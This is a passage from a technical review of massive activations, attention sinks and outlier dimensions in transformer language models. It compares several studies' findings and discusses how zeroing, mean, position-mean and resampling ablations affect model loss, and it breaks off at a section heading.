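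They also worked out what the block does when one input coordinate $i$ has a very large positive value $c$. Each inner unit $j$ receives about $c\,g_{ji}$ through the gate and $c\,u_{ji}$ through the other projection. SiLU passes the first of these on if $g_{ji}$ is positive and suppresses it if $g_{ji}$ is negative, so

$$F(x) \approx c^2 \sum_{j:\, g_{ji} > 0} g_{ji}\, u_{ji}\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. For dimension 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients. That column has nearly all its size in a few entries, which are the dimensions where the massive activations appear.

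The three papers mostly agree on the layer. Counting layers from 1, they place the first massive activations as follows:

| Model | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | – | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 5 | 4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, further-trained versions | – | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and versions of it | – | 6 or 7 | 2 |

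Mao and colleagues find that two layers write the large values in Qwen2.5-7B, while Shi and colleagues find one, perhaps because they report only where the values first appear. The gap of four or five layers for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain. Mao and colleagues studied a version that DeepSeek had trained further, but further training is unlikely to have moved the values that far. The groups also used different criteria. Mao and colleagues looked for a feed-forward output above 100 and more than ten times the median, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for a jump in the size of the whole vector. Anyone who wants to intervene just before or after the values appear should first find the layer in the model they are using.

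The papers also disagree about the effect of SiLU. Mao and colleagues compared the gate's values before and after SiLU at the first token. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, which supports the assumption that SiLU changes little, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The quadratic form could still hold in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the comparison covers all the inner units, while two or three of them account for most of the massive output. If those few units have large positive gate values, SiLU barely changes them.

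An intervention in Llama-3.2-1B provides better evidence. Mao and colleagues set dimension 894 of the first token to various values and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. Without intervention, the dimension held about 8.8 and the share was 0.89. The share stayed at 0.89 for every value down to −2.5 and dropped to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. At −25 the massive activations were gone. A pure square would have made them large again, since $(s \cdot x)^2$ ignores sign. The amplifier therefore responds to only one sign of $s \cdot x$, as expected with SiLU.

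The same experiment suggests that no single coordinate fully controls whether the first token becomes a sink. At $c = 0$ the first token had an ordinary value in dimension 894 and still drew 0.89 of the attention. Other parts of its vector must also have helped make it a sink, which fits better with a direction spread over several dimensions. Part of the remaining 0.46 is automatic. The first token can attend only to itself, and in a ten-token sentence with perfectly even attention its average share would be 0.29.

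### How attention uses a constant vector

RMSNorm makes tokens with massive values look almost the same. Suppose one token in a stream of 4,096 dimensions has values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two dimensions, another has 1,600 and 800 in the same two, and all other entries are unrelated numbers of size 0.2. After RMSNorm, both tokens have 57.2 and 28.6 in the two dimensions and less than 0.01 everywhere else. The rest of each vector is still in the stream, but it barely affects the next block's input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B such tokens differ before block 4 and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

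An attention head compares tokens through two further projections. It computes a query $q$ from the token that is attending and a key $k_t$ from each token it can attend to, and turns the scores into weights with softmax:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}, \qquad z_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The key is a matrix times the normalized vector. For a token with massive values, it is therefore the sum of a few fixed vectors with nearly fixed coefficients, whatever the text. If a head's queries usually point toward this fixed key, the token gets a high score from almost every other token. Suppose that a head is choosing among 100 tokens and that 99 of them have the same score. If the remaining token scores 3 points higher, it gets 17% of the weight. If it scores 8 points higher, it gets 97%.

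Such a token is useful because a head's softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant to the head. A head copies value vectors from the tokens it attends to, and sink tokens tend to have small ones. A head that puts most of its weight on the sink therefore adds little to the stream. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes this as a way of scaling down the head's output.

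Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. They tested this by training a model whose loss counted only tokens beyond the first 1,024 positions. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13% while perplexity stayed at 10.1, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. So the size of the massive values is a poor measure of how much a model uses sinks.

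Researchers disagree about whether sinks need massive activations. Shi and colleagues observed strong sinks in Qwen3-4B just after the layer where the massive activations appear, and they treat the sinks as a consequence of those activations. The intervention on dimension 894 supports this for an ordinary trained model, because the sink weakened when the massive values disappeared. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with other kinds of normalization, and those models had sinks without massive values. Massive values appear to be the usual way models make sinks, but models can learn other ways.

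Shi and colleagues also tested which parts of the constant vector matter to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they set some of the first token's dimensions to zero at the input to attention in the layers after the massive activations appear. Zeroing the dimensions with the largest values reduced accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is about chance on a test with two answer choices. When they instead zeroed dimensions with large learned scales in RMSNorm, accuracy was 81.0%. Attention thus depends heavily on the few large values and can work without many of the other dimensions.

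If a direction's only function is to create a sink, a fixed value should work as well as the original, provided it is the value that tokens with massive values normally have in that direction. An average over all tokens would differ from that value, because most tokens have no massive values.

### Shrinking everything else

The second proposed function is to rescale the rest of the vector. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that dimensions that are large at most tokens, which it calls "residual sinks", do this. The argument depends on RMSNorm's learned scales, also known as norm weights. In one model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large at every token shown, and its norm weight was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. RMSNorm includes the large value when it calculates the length used to rescale the vector, and the small weight then removes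 most of that value from the output.

To see the effect, write $\gamma_k$ for the norm weights, so that the output of RMSNorm is $y_k = \gamma_k \sqrt{d}\, h_k / \|h\|$. Suppose that there is one outlier dimension $o$, and let $\rho = |h_o| / \|h\|$ be its share of the vector's length. The squared root-mean-square size of the output is

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k y_k^2 = \gamma_o^2\,\rho^2 + \sum_{k \neq o} \gamma_k^2\, \frac{h_k^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

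Let $\gamma_{\max}$ be the largest norm weight in absolute size, and suppose that the outlier's weight is at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, so $|\gamma_o| \le \varepsilon\,\gamma_{\max}$. The squares $h_k^2/\|h\|^2$ over the other dimensions add up to $1 - \rho^2$. Replacing each of their weights by $\gamma_{\max}$ can only make the sum larger, which gives

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-\rho^2) + \varepsilon^2\rho^2}$$

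For $\varepsilon < 1$, the right-hand side falls as $\rho$ grows. With $\gamma_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.004$, it is 0.87 at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.44 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.14 at $\rho = 0.99$. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions whose ordinary entries have size 1, the last two cases correspond to outliers of about 93 and 318. Raising this one entry from 93 to 318 therefore cuts the size of everything else by about two-thirds.

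The inequality is only an upper bound, so a falling bound doesn't prove that the output shrinks. But if all the other norm weights equal $\gamma_{\max}$ and the outlier's weight is exactly $\varepsilon\,\gamma_{\max}$, the two sides are equal. This is close to the measured case, where most weights are near 1.

Massive activations also shrink the rest of the vector, as the example of two tokens showed. The next block's attention uses the massive values themselves to build the sink's key, whereas a residual sink's small norm weight discards the large value once it has shrunk the rest of the vector. Norm weights are therefore a clue to what a large value does, and they are easy to check before running any removal experiment.

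Some models have residual sinks without attention sinks on ordinary tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a built-in learned sink, so its attention heads don't need to use a real token as one. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found residual sinks in GPT-OSS, but no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, where a gate can reduce attention outputs directly, the largest activation was only 38.5, but dimension 1,572 was still larger than all others across tokens. The same dimension can also serve both functions. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1,423 has a massive value at the first token and a large value at most other tokens, so zeroing it everywhere would disturb both functions.

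PCA can miss residual sinks because it subtracts the mean. A dimension with the value 100 at every token contributes nothing to PC1, but it would appear among the outlier dimensions and in the mean vector. Top principal components and outlier dimensions may therefore pick out large values with different functions.

The effect of removing a residual sink depends on how much its value varies between tokens. If $\rho$ is the same at every token, the large value scales features by a constant factor, and replacing it with a fixed value should do little harm. If $\rho$ differs between tokens, the large value makes some tokens' features stronger than others', and a fixed replacement would erase that difference. The paper does not establish why models need such rescaling to train well.

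### Favoring frequent words at the output

The third function appears in the last layer, where most massive activations have already gone. Macocco and colleagues had their eight models predict the first token of the word after each 100-word passage. They then set the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero, or kept only those dimensions and zeroed all the others. These are the models' accuracies in percent:

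| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

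Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outlier dimensions favored frequent tokens in this way in five of the eight models. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B barely used theirs for prediction. StableLM-2-12B lost accuracy but did not favor any particular token.

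The final score of a token $t$ is a sum over dimensions, which makes it possible to separate the contribution of the outlier dimensions $O$ from the rest:

$$z_t = \sum_{k \in O} E_{tk}\, y_k + \sum_{k \notin O} E_{tk}\, y_k$$

Here $y$ is the last normalized vector and $E$ is the matrix that turns it into scores. When Pythia-12B predicts one of the favored tokens, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to that token's score as the other 5,084 together. They raise the score of "the" by about the same amount, around 5 points, even when the model correctly doesn't predict it. When the model predicts "States", for example, the outlier dimensions still favor "the", but the other dimensions outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term that favors frequent tokens, and that the rest of the vector corrects this term according to context.

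This suggests that replacing the last-layer outliers with their averages would do much less damage than zeroing them. Macocco and colleagues only zeroed them, so this is untested.

The preference for frequent words appears before most of the outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often. A sizable group of outliers emerged around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them started to matter soon afterward. Evidently, the existing preference moved into a few specialized dimensions during training. The outliers in Pythia-12B also tend to coincide with unusually high weights in the final normalization, whereas residual sinks have tiny norm weights. High weights would make sense if the output uses the large values directly.

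The results may not hold for other kinds of model or layer. As Macocco and colleagues note, Puccetti and colleagues found in 2022 that removing extreme dimensions from BERT made it predict frequent words more often. BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and the earlier study chose its dimensions by different criteria.

### What PC1 predicts

Delisle and Tan tested whether PC1 carries information about the text by checking whether its value at a token helps predict entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), token frequency, position or sink attention. In the eight models they tested, PC1 mostly did no better than a random direction, even though it holds most of the variance in the models' middle layers.

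A direction can be essential for attention sinks and still be nearly useless for predicting properties of the text. In the toy sequence where only the first of 128 tokens is large, PC1 identifies that token perfectly. But a linear prediction of position from PC1 would explain only about 2% of the variance, because PC1 does not distinguish the other 127 tokens from each other. PC1 would also predict frequency and entropy poorly, since they vary mainly among those 127 tokens.

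If Gemma 2 2B follows the same pattern, Deng and colleagues' claim that their scaffold is semantically informative must depend mainly on the directions after PC1.

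## Choosing how to remove a direction

Removing a direction from the residual stream means replacing its value with some number, which later blocks process like any other. The choice of number can determine the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting PC1 to its average over all tokens raises the loss by two nats, but setting it to its average at each position leaves the loss unchanged to three decimals.

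### What each operation writes

Let $a_t = v \cdot h_t$ be the coefficient of the token at position $t$ along a unit vector $v$. Removing a single direction means changing this coefficient to some new value $a'_t$ and leaving the rest of the vector alone:

$$h'_t = h_t + (a'_t - a_t)\,v$$

Zeroing a coordinate sets $a'_t = 0$ when $v$ is the axis of one dimension. Projection removal does the same for any direction, or for several at once. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $P = VV^\top$, then

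$$h'_t = h_t - P h_t$$

If the columns of $V$ are not perpendicular, as with directions from a sparse dictionary, the correct projection matrix is $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. Subtracting the components separately would remove their overlap more than once.

Both operations test whether the model needs the direction to be present. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, therefore treats a large loss after completely removing a head by zeroing it as evidence only that the model needs that head to be present.

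Projection about the mean, usually called mean replacement, sets the coefficient to its average over all tokens:

$$h'_t = h_t - P(h_t - \mu)$$

This tests dependence on variation, but it removes two kinds of variation together: differences between tokens of the same text and differences between texts. Position-mean replacement removes only the second kind. It uses a separate average $\mu_t$ for each position, taken over many texts:

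$$h'_t = h_t - P(h_t - \mu_t)$$

A model can pass this test and still need the first position to differ enormously from the rest.

Resampling takes the component from a vector $\tilde h$ that the model produced on another input:

$$h'_t = h_t - P(h_t - \tilde h)$$

Resampling replaces the coefficient with one that the model really produces, though perhaps not at this kind of token. It also tests whether the model depends on the coefficient's variation, since the model should fail if it needs the coefficient to match the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists another option, proposed by Li and Janson in 2024, which is to search for the constant that does the least damage. If even the best constant hurts performance, the model needs the component to vary. None of these operations tests whether the model needs the direction during training.

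The toy sequence from earlier, with a coefficient of 3,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 at the others, shows how far apart the operations are:

| Operation | First token | Other 127 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3,000 | 0 |
| Zeroing or projection removal | 0 | 0 |
| Overall mean | 23 | 23 |
| Position mean | 3,000 | 0 |
| Resampling from any position | 0, or 3,000 in one draw of 128 | 0, or 3,000 in one draw of 128 |
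| Resampling from the same position | 3,000 | 0 |

Replacing every token's coefficient with the overall mean, about 23, gives them all a value that no token had. This removes almost as much of the large coefficient as zeroing does, and it also changes the ordinary tokens. In the toy sequence, their vectors are about 45 long, so adding a coefficient of 23 gives each of them a cosine of 0.46 with $v$, the direction that used to mark the first token. A rise in loss could come from either change.

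The average squared size of the edit shows when zeroing and mean replacement will agree. For any constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + (\bar a - c)^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the average coefficient. In the toy sequence this comes to 70,313 for zeroing and 69,763 for the mean, so the two edits are nearly the same. For a dimension that holds 100 at every token, zeroing makes an edit of 10,000 and mean replacement makes none. What matters is how large the average is compared with the spread.

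*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind for individual units in seven language models. In five models, where average activations were close to zero, the accuracy lost by zeroing units and the accuracy lost by replacing them with their means had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In Gemma and GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlations were 0.766 and 0.541.

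Replacing each coefficient with the mean at its position preserves a large value only if that value always occurs at the same position. Suppose each text also has a period with a coefficient of 3,000, equally likely to fall on any of the 127 later positions. The mean at each of those positions is then about 24. Position-mean replacement keeps the first token's coefficient at 3,000 but sets those of the period and all the ordinary tokens to about 24.

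### Why resampling often does more damage

Replacing $a$ with an independent draw from the same distribution produces an average squared change of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$, twice as much as replacing it with the mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that any replacement does harm in two ways, by removing information about the context and by giving later layers activations unlike those that occurred in training.

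One study replaced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a small open model, and measured the loss. It rose from 1.89 nats to 2.43 with averages, 2.49 with zeros, and between 4.52 and 5.88 with resampled values. The study's own method, which uses each neuron's most common value, raised it the least, to 2.35. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, and these unusual inputs may account for some of the extra damage. Using the most common value also doesn't solve the problem for a massive activation, since in the toy sequence that value is 0 and the method is the same as zeroing.

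How replacement values are sampled matters as much as the decision to resample. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders by how much damage replacing them did, then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another training run. When a feature could receive any of its usual values at any token, 4% had a match. This rose to 83% when they left a feature at zero wherever it was inactive and drew only nonzero values elsewhere, and to 87% when they drew from similar positions. Unrestricted sampling presumably turns on first-token features at ordinary tokens and usually turns them off at the first token.

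Zeroing can also overstate how well a component works on its own. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which keeps a small part of a model and replaces everything else. When the replacements were zeros, 33% of the model's predictions stayed the same, compared with 3% when they were resampled values. The paper attributes the difference to zeroing also deleting the components that push against the predicted token. Keeping only a few large directions and zeroing the rest should produce the same bias.

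### Two operations that share the name "mean"

The best-known comparison of zeroing with averaging uses a different average from the ones above. In their 2024 paper, Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the massive values themselves over 100 texts and wrote the mean back only where a massive activation occurred. In the toy sequence, this would put 3,000 back at the first token. The edit was harmless in Llama 2 7B and 13B, while zeroing badly damaged both models. In the 13B model, the two massive activations average −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of only 14.6 and 8.0. Zeroing them once, at layer 4, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, an increase in loss of about 7.1 nats. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 4.88 and changed accuracy from 71.94% to 71.92%.

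Owen and colleagues refined the procedure by computing one average for massive activations at the first token and another for those at later tokens, since the two groups differ greatly in size. They took the averages from one collection of text and tested them on three others. On Wikipedia text, zeroing raised the perplexity of Falcon-7B from 10.89 to 109.65, that of Llama-3.2-3B from 7.26 to 18,441 and that of Mistral 7B from 4.99 to about 26 million, but that of Gemma-2-9B only from 6.38 to 7.09. Using the averages instead of zeros restored the original perplexity in all four models. Zeroing tended to do more harm in models whose largest activation rises steeply in the first few layers, stays flat and falls steeply near the end, though it also badly harmed Gemma-7B, which doesn't fit this pattern.

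The edit raised Mistral 7B's loss by 15.5 nats, to 17.1. Guessing uniformly among its 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats. The edited model was therefore confidently wrong, which missing information alone doesn't explain. At least 6.7 nats of the increase must come from later blocks mishandling vectors that didn't occur in training.

Replacing massive activations with their average was harmless, which shows that the model doesn't need their exact size. The experiment can't show whether the model needs them to occur at some tokens and not at others. One has to run the model first to find where they occur, and the average is written only there, so the edited stream still has large values at the same tokens.

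### Eight models under the same edits

Delisle and Tan edited PC1 in the middle of eight models. They set its coefficient to the overall mean or to the position mean, and for comparison they removed PC2 or a random direction, averaging over five random directions. The table gives each unedited model's cross-entropy in nats, followed by the change that each edit caused:

| Model | Unedited loss | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
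|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
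| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 behave like the toy sequence. Replacing the PC1 coefficient with its overall mean raises the loss from 2.600 to 4.610 nats in Llama and from 3.929 to 4.728 in GPT-2, while replacing it with the mean for each position barely changes the loss. These are also the two models in which PC1 is no longer dominant when the first position is excluded. From the middle layer onward, both models need a large coefficient at the first token, but using the same value for every text does no measurable harm, so the damage from the overall mean is not evidence that PC1 carries information about what the text says.

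Qwen-2.5-7B fails under both edits. Its loss rises from 2.578 to 8.443 nats with the overall mean and to 4.437 with the position mean. The earlier refits of PC1 showed that this model also has large coefficients at some later tokens. If these tokens fall at different positions in different texts, position means erase their large values, as with the period in the toy example. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B also have large values at later tokens. Position means undo 65% of the loss increase caused by the overall mean in Pythia-160M, 74% in Pythia-1.4B and 26% in Pythia-6.9B.

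It is tempting to read the remaining 1.86 nats in Qwen as proof that PC1 carries meaning there. But the model may only need large values at the right tokens, whatever their exact size. A replacement with two levels would test this:

$$a'_t = \begin{cases} m_{\text{large}} & \text{if } |a_t| > \tau \\ m_{\text{small}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold that separates large coefficients from ordinary ones, and $m_{\text{large}}$ and $m_{\text{small}}$ are the averages of those two groups. If the loss returned to about 2.578, the finer variation along PC1 would be irrelevant to Qwen's predictions. The comparison doesn't include this run, but the results for Mistral 7B make that outcome plausible, because Mistral also has massive activations at punctuation and some common words, and using averages for the first and later tokens did not harm its performance.

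Editing PC1 has little effect on the Gemma models. Replacing its component with the overall mean raises the loss by 0.18 nats in Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B, and using position means instead reduces both increases to 0.003 or less. Owen and colleagues found a much larger effect in Gemma-2-2B when they zeroed its massive activations, which raised the loss by about 2.5 nats, some fourteen times as much as the overall-mean edit. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing raised the loss by only 0.11 nats, less than the 0.33 from the overall-mean edit. Owen and colleagues edited single coordinates at the layer where the large values first appear and used contexts of 4,096 tokens, while Delisle and Tan edited one direction in the middle of the model and used short paragraphs. Neither study's figure is a general measure of how much a Gemma model depends on its large values.

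A direction's variance poorly predicts how much removing it harms the model. PC1 holds 97% of the variance in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but replacing the component along it with its overall mean raises the loss two and a half times as much in Llama. PC2 holds at most about 3% of the variance in GPT-2, yet removing it raises the loss by 0.29 nats, more than a third of the increase from removing PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing PC2 does less harm than removing a random direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 lowers the loss by 0.09 nats, and the reason is unclear.

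Removing any one of the random directions raises the loss by at most 0.013 nats on average, but it also changes the activations much less than removing PC1 does. The comparison has no position-mean run for PC2, so the 0.29-nat increase in GPT-2 could come from losing position information, content information or both.

### Removing the source instead of the value

One can also stop the model from writing the large value in the first place. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) did this in Llama 3 8B by leaving out what one early feed-forward block adds to the start marker:

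$$h^{(\ell+1)}_{\text{start}} = h^{(\ell)}_{\text{start}} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h_{\text{start}})$$

No attention sinks formed at any depth. This edit needs no replacement value, because the stream keeps what it held before. However, it also removes everything else the block would have written to the start marker.

Delisle and Tan made a narrower edit, subtracting only the PC1 component $Pm$ from the output $m$ of an early feed-forward block. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at one layer raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910 nats, while removing a random direction perpendicular to PC1 left it at 2.600. The edit in the middle of the same model raised the loss only to 4.610 nats. That edit comes after half the layers have used the large value, so it measures only how much the remaining half depends on it.

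They then put the original PC1 coefficient back at the middle layer. The loss stayed at 10.819, so restoring the coefficient alone couldn't repair the damage that had already occurred in the first half of the model. In Pythia-6.9B, however, restoring it lowered the loss from 3.209 to 3.028, compared with 2.969 without any edit.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this layer is the second. Mao and colleagues also found the first massive activations there in a further-trained version of the model, whereas Shi and colleagues reported the sixth or seventh layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding layer is the fourth, as other groups also found, and the cut there raised the loss from 2.579 to 10.111.

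Delisle and Tan applied the same treatment in GPT-2 to the two early blocks that write the most along PC1, one at a time. The loss fell slightly, from 3.929 to 3.913 for one and 3.926 for the other. Replacing the PC1 coefficient in the middle of the model raises the loss by 0.80 nats, so the model does use it. Other blocks probably write enough along PC1 to make up for the missing one.

A single edit may also miss values that the model writes more than once. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, which uses less compute and stores the past in a fixed-size memory. The massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer and can shrink in between, so the researchers deleted the four largest coordinates at the input of every such layer. Across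 six models and eleven benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 21.9% to 63.6% of its original value.

### Disabled weights in BERT

The early work on BERT removed outlier dimensions by editing weights. BERT normalizes after each addition to the stream, not before each block, and it uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry $\bar x$ and adds a learned bias:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - \bar x}{\sigma} + \beta_k$$

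Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries. Setting both $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ to zero makes $y_k$ zero for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues did this for dimensions 308 and 381 in all 12 layers of BERT-base, changing 48 of about 110 million parameters. They chose these dimensions because both parameters were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers.

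BERT's loss at filling in missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53 nats. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, disabling two dimensions raised the same loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling random pairs of dimensions changed either model's loss by only 0.01. Besides the drop of 44.1 points on sentence similarity mentioned earlier, BERT lost 32.3 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 27.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

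The damage came from removing the same coordinate in layer after layer, and large weights alone did not explain it. When the researchers disabled the model's 24 largest scales and their biases, wherever they were, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead raised it to 3.42. Disabling the two outlier dimensions in only the last layer did little, and the damage grew as the researchers included earlier layers.

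GPT-2 seemed more robust. Disabling one dimension in its 770-million-parameter version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and Kovaleva and colleagues attributed this robustness to the model's size. But they also used a different operation. Because GPT-2 normalizes before each block, they disabled the weights that the feed-forward blocks use to write to the dimension. The starting vectors and the attention blocks could still contribute to it. Disabling six dimensions raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

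*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the BERT experiment with five training runs per task. Removing the two dimensions lowered the sentence-similarity score from 89.0 to 35.7, with a standard deviation of 15.3 between runs. The well-known 44-point result therefore came from a single run of a test whose results vary widely. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell more consistently, from 84.5 to 58.4 with a standard deviation of 3.3.

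They also pointed out that disabling the weights is equivalent to zeroing the coordinate in the layer's output, which makes the BERT results a test of presence. They redefined an outlier dimension as one whose removal did at least five times as much damage on a chosen task as removing an ordinary dimension. Outlier dimensions therefore matter to the model by definition, and the informative question is how many dimensions with unusual weights fail the test.

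The 2022 paper also offered an explanation for the damage. In an example from a late layer of BERT, many attention heads concentrated on a few tokens, and removing the outliers eliminated this pattern. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with large values in the outlier dimensions tended to receive more attention. The values also correlated with how common a token is, most strongly in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308.

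To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. The first model's training text had a separator token after every sentence, and removing its worst outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second had about a tenth as many separators, and its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones, and its accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%. This smaller drop supports a role for frequency, but the third model also started with lower accuracy, as they acknowledge, so it may have had less room to fall.

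Kovaleva and colleagues took the 44-point effect to mean that BERT relies heavily on these features, but later work on massive activations in Llama 2 showed that zeroing a constant can be just as damaging. The loss of a constant may not explain the damage to BERT, because BERT's outlier dimensions are large at up to 95% of tokens and their values vary with word frequency. The original experiment could be changed to test this by setting $\gamma_k$ to zero and $\beta_k$ to the coordinate's average in that layer, so that BERT keeps the constant and loses only the variation.

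## What else changes when a large direction is removed

Removing a large direction makes the next normalization step divide by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left in the token's vector. Later blocks then produce different outputs, which can add to the damage or compensate for it. Any rise in loss includes these side effects, so a small rise doesn't prove that the model hardly uses the direction.

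### How much normalization enlarges the rest

Split a token's vector into its component along a unit direction $v$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it, so that $h = a v + r$. RMSNorm returns $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$. The remainder therefore comes out as $\sqrt{d}\,r/\|h\|$ before the removal and as $\sqrt{d}\,r/\|r\|$ after it, which means that it grows by a factor of

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\|r\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}, \qquad s = \frac{a^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

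Here $s$ is the direction's share of the token's squared length. For several perpendicular directions, $s$ is the sum of their shares. The factor stays close to 1 for small shares and then rises steeply:

| Share removed | Growth of everything else |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 32 |

The first token of the toy sequence has a coefficient of 3,000 along $v$ and a remainder about 45 long, so $v$ accounts for 99.98% of the vector's squared length, and removing it enlarges the remainder by a factor of about 67. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 24 random directions account for about 1% of a vector's squared length on average. Removing them enlarges the rest by about half a percent, so removing random directions reproduces almost none of the rescaling caused by removing a large one.

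The formula must be applied to each token's own share, not to a variance share from PCA. In the toy sequence, the factor is 67 at the first token and 1 at all the others, but using $v$'s 97% share of the variance would give a factor of about 6.

Removing the large coefficient scales up the remainder by a factor of 67. The coefficient had shrunk the remainder to 1/67 of the usual size, so this restores it to that size and doesn't give the next block enormous numbers. The next block's input at the first token then resembles its input at an ordinary token. Attention heads lose the constant vector that made the first token a sink, and they also receive content from that token that normalization had almost erased.

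Removing a dimension that is large at every token causes a different problem. Suppose the dimension always holds 100 and the remainder is again 45 long. Zeroing the dimension makes the remainder 2.4 times larger after normalization at every token. Attention scores multiply queries by keys, so if the heads ignore the large dimension and don't normalize queries and keys separately, the scores grow about sixfold. If one token's score was 1 higher than another's, it becomes about 6 higher, and the ratio of their attention weights goes from 2.7 to about 400. Heads that used to spread their attention would concentrate on single tokens.

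Replacing the coefficient with some other value $a'$ changes the remainder by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2+\|r\|^2}{a'^2+\|r\|^2}}$$

Setting the massive value to the overall mean of 23 still makes the first token's remainder grow 59-fold, while the remainders of the other 127 tokens shrink by 11%. Writing the usual massive value back, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did in Llama 2, keeps this factor close to 1. Their edit did no harm, but it preserved both the attention sink and the scale, so we can't tell from it which of the two the model needs.

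### Directions that overlap the average vector

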